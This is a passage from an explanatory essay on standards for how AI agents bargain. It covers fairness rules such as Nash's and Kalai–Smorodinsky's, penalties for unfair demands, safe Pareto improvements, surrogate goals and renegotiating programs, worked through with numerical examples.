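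Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side does worse than it would under a fair one. An agent could list deals that are increasingly unfair to itself and in which the other side also gets less at each step, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with its own payoff first. If the other agent does the same from its own starting point, they may find a deal that both accept. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that it doesn't consider exploitative.

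In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the *other* player thinks it should get. Suppose Alder's agent follows the standard, which uses Nash's rule, and Birch's outside agent follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. They are dividing 100 hours on the laboratory instrument, and each hour is worth 1 to Alder and 0.5 to Birch.

| Outcome | Alder's gain | Birch's gain | What is lost |
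|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule | 50 | 25 | Nothing |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 37.5 | 31.25 | Nothing |
| Armstrong's proposal | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 hours |
| Alder accepts Birch's claim just under 80% of the time | Just under 30 | Just under 25 | About one deal in five |

Armstrong's proposal gives Birch no more than Nash's rule would, so Birch gains nothing by inventing a different rule. It is also better for Alder than refusing at random, because it takes away only Birch's extra hours instead of sometimes destroying the whole deal. But agents would need a way to shrink the deal. For example, in a division of money, the outside agent might have to give 10 of its 60 to a third party.

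One commenter worried that the proposal gives Birch no incentive to be reasonable, since Birch would get 25 no matter how little it thought Alder should have. A spiteful agent could say that Alder deserves nothing. Yudkowsky's version discourages this by making the other side lose a little for each step away from fairness. The commenter thought the penalty could be tiny, so most of the benefit of Armstrong's proposal would remain.

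Whether signatories should penalise an honest outsider depends on what the penalty is for. Stastny and colleagues argue that agents should treat disagreement about fairness differently from defection. The outside developer never agreed to Nash's rule, so it hasn't wronged anyone by using a different one. But signatories can't observe its motives, and a developer that wants more than its share can find a principle that justifies a larger one.

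Consistency is some evidence that an outside agent is honest. In Birch's position, an agent using the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule claims 12.5 more hours than it would get under Nash's rule, and in Alder's position it claims 12.5 fewer. An honest agent applies the rule in both positions, while an opportunist switches to Nash's when that gives it more hours. If the outside agent is consistent and holds both positions equally often, it gains no hours by using its own rule, so there is nothing to deter. But an agent that represents only companies like Birch could be consistent and still gain hours, so consistency wouldn't show whether a specialised agent is honest.

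A harsh penalty would also favor the more widely used rule, regardless of the arguments for it. Suppose 70% of agents follow one rule and 30% another, agents with the same rule get 50 each, and agents with different rules always refuse each other. The larger group averages 35 and the smaller one 15, whichever rule is better. The smaller group would feel pressure to switch, and customers in both groups would lose deals. Signatories can justify denying an honest outsider the extra gain from its rule, but they don't need to deny it the whole deal.

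### Accepting more than one rule

A standards body could avoid many of these disputes by publishing a set of acceptable rules. A signatory's agent would accept an outcome based on any rule in the set. If the set contained Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Birch's agent could use either without penalty.

As in the learning experiments, this flexibility would help mismatched agents cooperate but let an inflexible counterpart choose the rule. Stastny and colleagues call this the exploitability–robustness tradeoff, where robustness means the ability to cooperate with many kinds of counterpart. If a flexible agent tries to resist exploitation by favouring one rule, it becomes slower to agree with counterparts that prefer the other rule.

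Suppose the joint venture repeats every month, and both agents accept plans B and S. Each picks one at random every month until their choices match.

| How the first company's agent chooses | Average wait if the other agent chooses in the same way | Average wait if the other agent insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| B and S equally often | 2 months | 2 months |
| Its own favourite, B, 90% of the time | 5.6 months | 10 months |

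In the second row, a flexible counterpart also picks its own favourite, plan S, 90% of the time. Favouring B makes an inflexible counterpart wait five times as long, which might persuade its developer to compromise, but it also nearly triples the wait when both agents are flexible.

A published set at least limits how far anyone can exploit this flexibility. With Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in the set, an outside agent in Birch's position could claim 62.5 hours instead of 50, but not 90. In an ordinary division of money, both rules give 50–50, so the set wouldn't justify a demand for 60 unless the parties had different fallbacks. Adding the utilitarian rule would make the set more inclusive but easier to exploit, because that rule can give one party nearly everything.

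The standard could require an outside agent to name one rule from the set in advance and use it in every position. This would stop the agent from picking whichever rule suited it in each deal, and would be less demanding for the outside developer than adopting the whole standard.

### Making failure less costly

*Safe Pareto improvements* are meant to reduce the damage from a failed negotiation without settling what is fair. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term for a change in how representatives bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the representatives would have bargained. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory. To avoid the fighting, they could tell their representatives to hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory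 equals its chance of winning the war.

Another method gives an agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to attract threats. Suppose a company fears that someone will threaten to destroy its data. It could build an agent that cares slightly more about keeping a worthless digital token than about keeping the data. Someone making a threat would then do better to target the token, and carrying out the threat would do no real harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017.

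The renegotiating programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues study are another example. In the joint venture, they would work like this:

1. Each company submits a program with a default plan. The first company's default is B and the second's is S.
2. The programs read each other's code and find that their defaults would make the venture collapse.
3. Each program produces a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. The set can depend on the other program.
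4. If the sets overlap, an agreed *selection function* picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Otherwise, the programs follow their defaults.

The programs must be able to use shared lotteries over the plans. The worst efficient outcome for the first company is plan S, which gives it 2 million, and the worst for the second is plan B, which gives it 1 million. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs, (2, 1), the *Pareto meet minimum*. Each company can safely add outcomes that give the other company exactly its minimum and itself at least its own.

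The first company's additions then range from (2, 1) to (4, 1), and the second's range from (2, 1) to (2, 2). The two ranges overlap at (2, 1), which the companies could reach by giving equal chances to plan B, plan S and no venture. This is worse than a coin toss between the two plans, which would give them 3 and 1.5, but much better than a guaranteed collapse.

The first company doesn't weaken its position by making this offer, because the second company would get 1 million from plan B anyway. If the first company offered more, the second would have a reason to reject plan B and hold out for that offer. The sets also have to depend on the other program, because if a company always included (2, 1), the selection function might choose it even when the other company would have accepted something better for that company.

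#### Where the guarantee helps

This method guarantees nothing useful when two agents can divide a profit of 100 in any way. The worst efficient outcome for each is 0, which is also what they get if talks fail. An outside agent that demands 60 would therefore still be refused.

The guarantee is valuable when failing to agree would be worse than surrendering. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) describes two countries that can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war in which each would lose 50. If both demand the whole territory, renegotiation ensures that neither does worse than if it had given up the territory peacefully. The countries don't need to agree on a fair division to get this guarantee, and a standard matters most in disputes of this kind.

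Developers need to agree on a format for their programs and a selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither side should care which selection function they use, because each can adjust its set of acceptable outcomes to compensate. Choosing one is more like choosing a programming language than a bargaining solution. An outside developer that rejects Nash's rule might accept such a format, but one that has never heard of the format would get no protection.

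#### What the agents must be able to verify

The result assumes that each agent knows the payoffs on both sides, can read the other's program and is certain that the other will follow it. Today's AI agents don't meet these conditions. A company may not want to show its agent's instructions to a rival, and reading a trained model's parameters doesn't reveal how it would behave in every negotiation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which may be easier to arrange. The paper finds that determining whether such an improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings.

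Each side must also believe that offering a fallback won't make the other bargain harder. DiGiovanni's agenda calls for more work on this assumption and acknowledges that the renegotiation algorithm needs reworking. The current version offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

A fallback can also encourage reckless demands, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. The agenda considers two requirements to prevent this. The first is that an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart accepts the fallback. The second is that it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse the fallback. An agent that always demands 60, but would have demanded 50 if it had known this, meets only the first requirement. The agenda leaves open whether the second is necessary.

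### When agents commit at different times

The renegotiation result assumes that each side chooses its program independently, without seeing what the other has done. DiGiovanni drops this assumption in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), which divides an interaction between two agents into two phases. In the first phase, each agent can commit to limits on how it will bargain, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. The second phase begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. The agents then exchange demands and either agree or turn to their alternatives.

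An agent in this model might use a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. A signatory's agent that always yielded would lose the whole 100 to this program, but one that never accepted less than 50 could still split it evenly.

The model also explains why an agent might choose not to learn something. If it can't yet make the commitment it wants, it could close its channel so that the other side gains nothing by committing first. But if the other side does the same, both could unknowingly make incompatible commitments. The model allows for this mistake because it doesn't assume that agents predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium.

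A reader suggested that incompatible commitments should reduce both sides' gains instead of eliminating them. Suppose each side demands 51% and can destroy part of what the other receives. Each limits the other to 49%, minus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47% instead of nothing. The extra penalty discourages greedier demands, but the method works only if each side can reduce the other's gain by a precise amount.

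The model leaves out several things that matter for a standard. It assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, so it excludes false reports about preferences. With only two agents, reputation has no explicit role, and the model doesn't represent the strategic choices of the developers who built them. It does count an auditable document that commits an agent to impartial bargaining as one kind of early, partial commitment. A bargaining standard could serve as such a commitment even if it left many details open.

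Early commitments can also rule out better options. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which prevents it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human is available. DiGiovanni also reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, so developers can't count on agents to find them unaided. A standard that required agents to refuse every unfair demand, whatever the consequences, could also rule out better options in a dangerous dispute. The standard could avoid this by allowing agents to renegotiate a failed deal when both sides would verifiably be better off.
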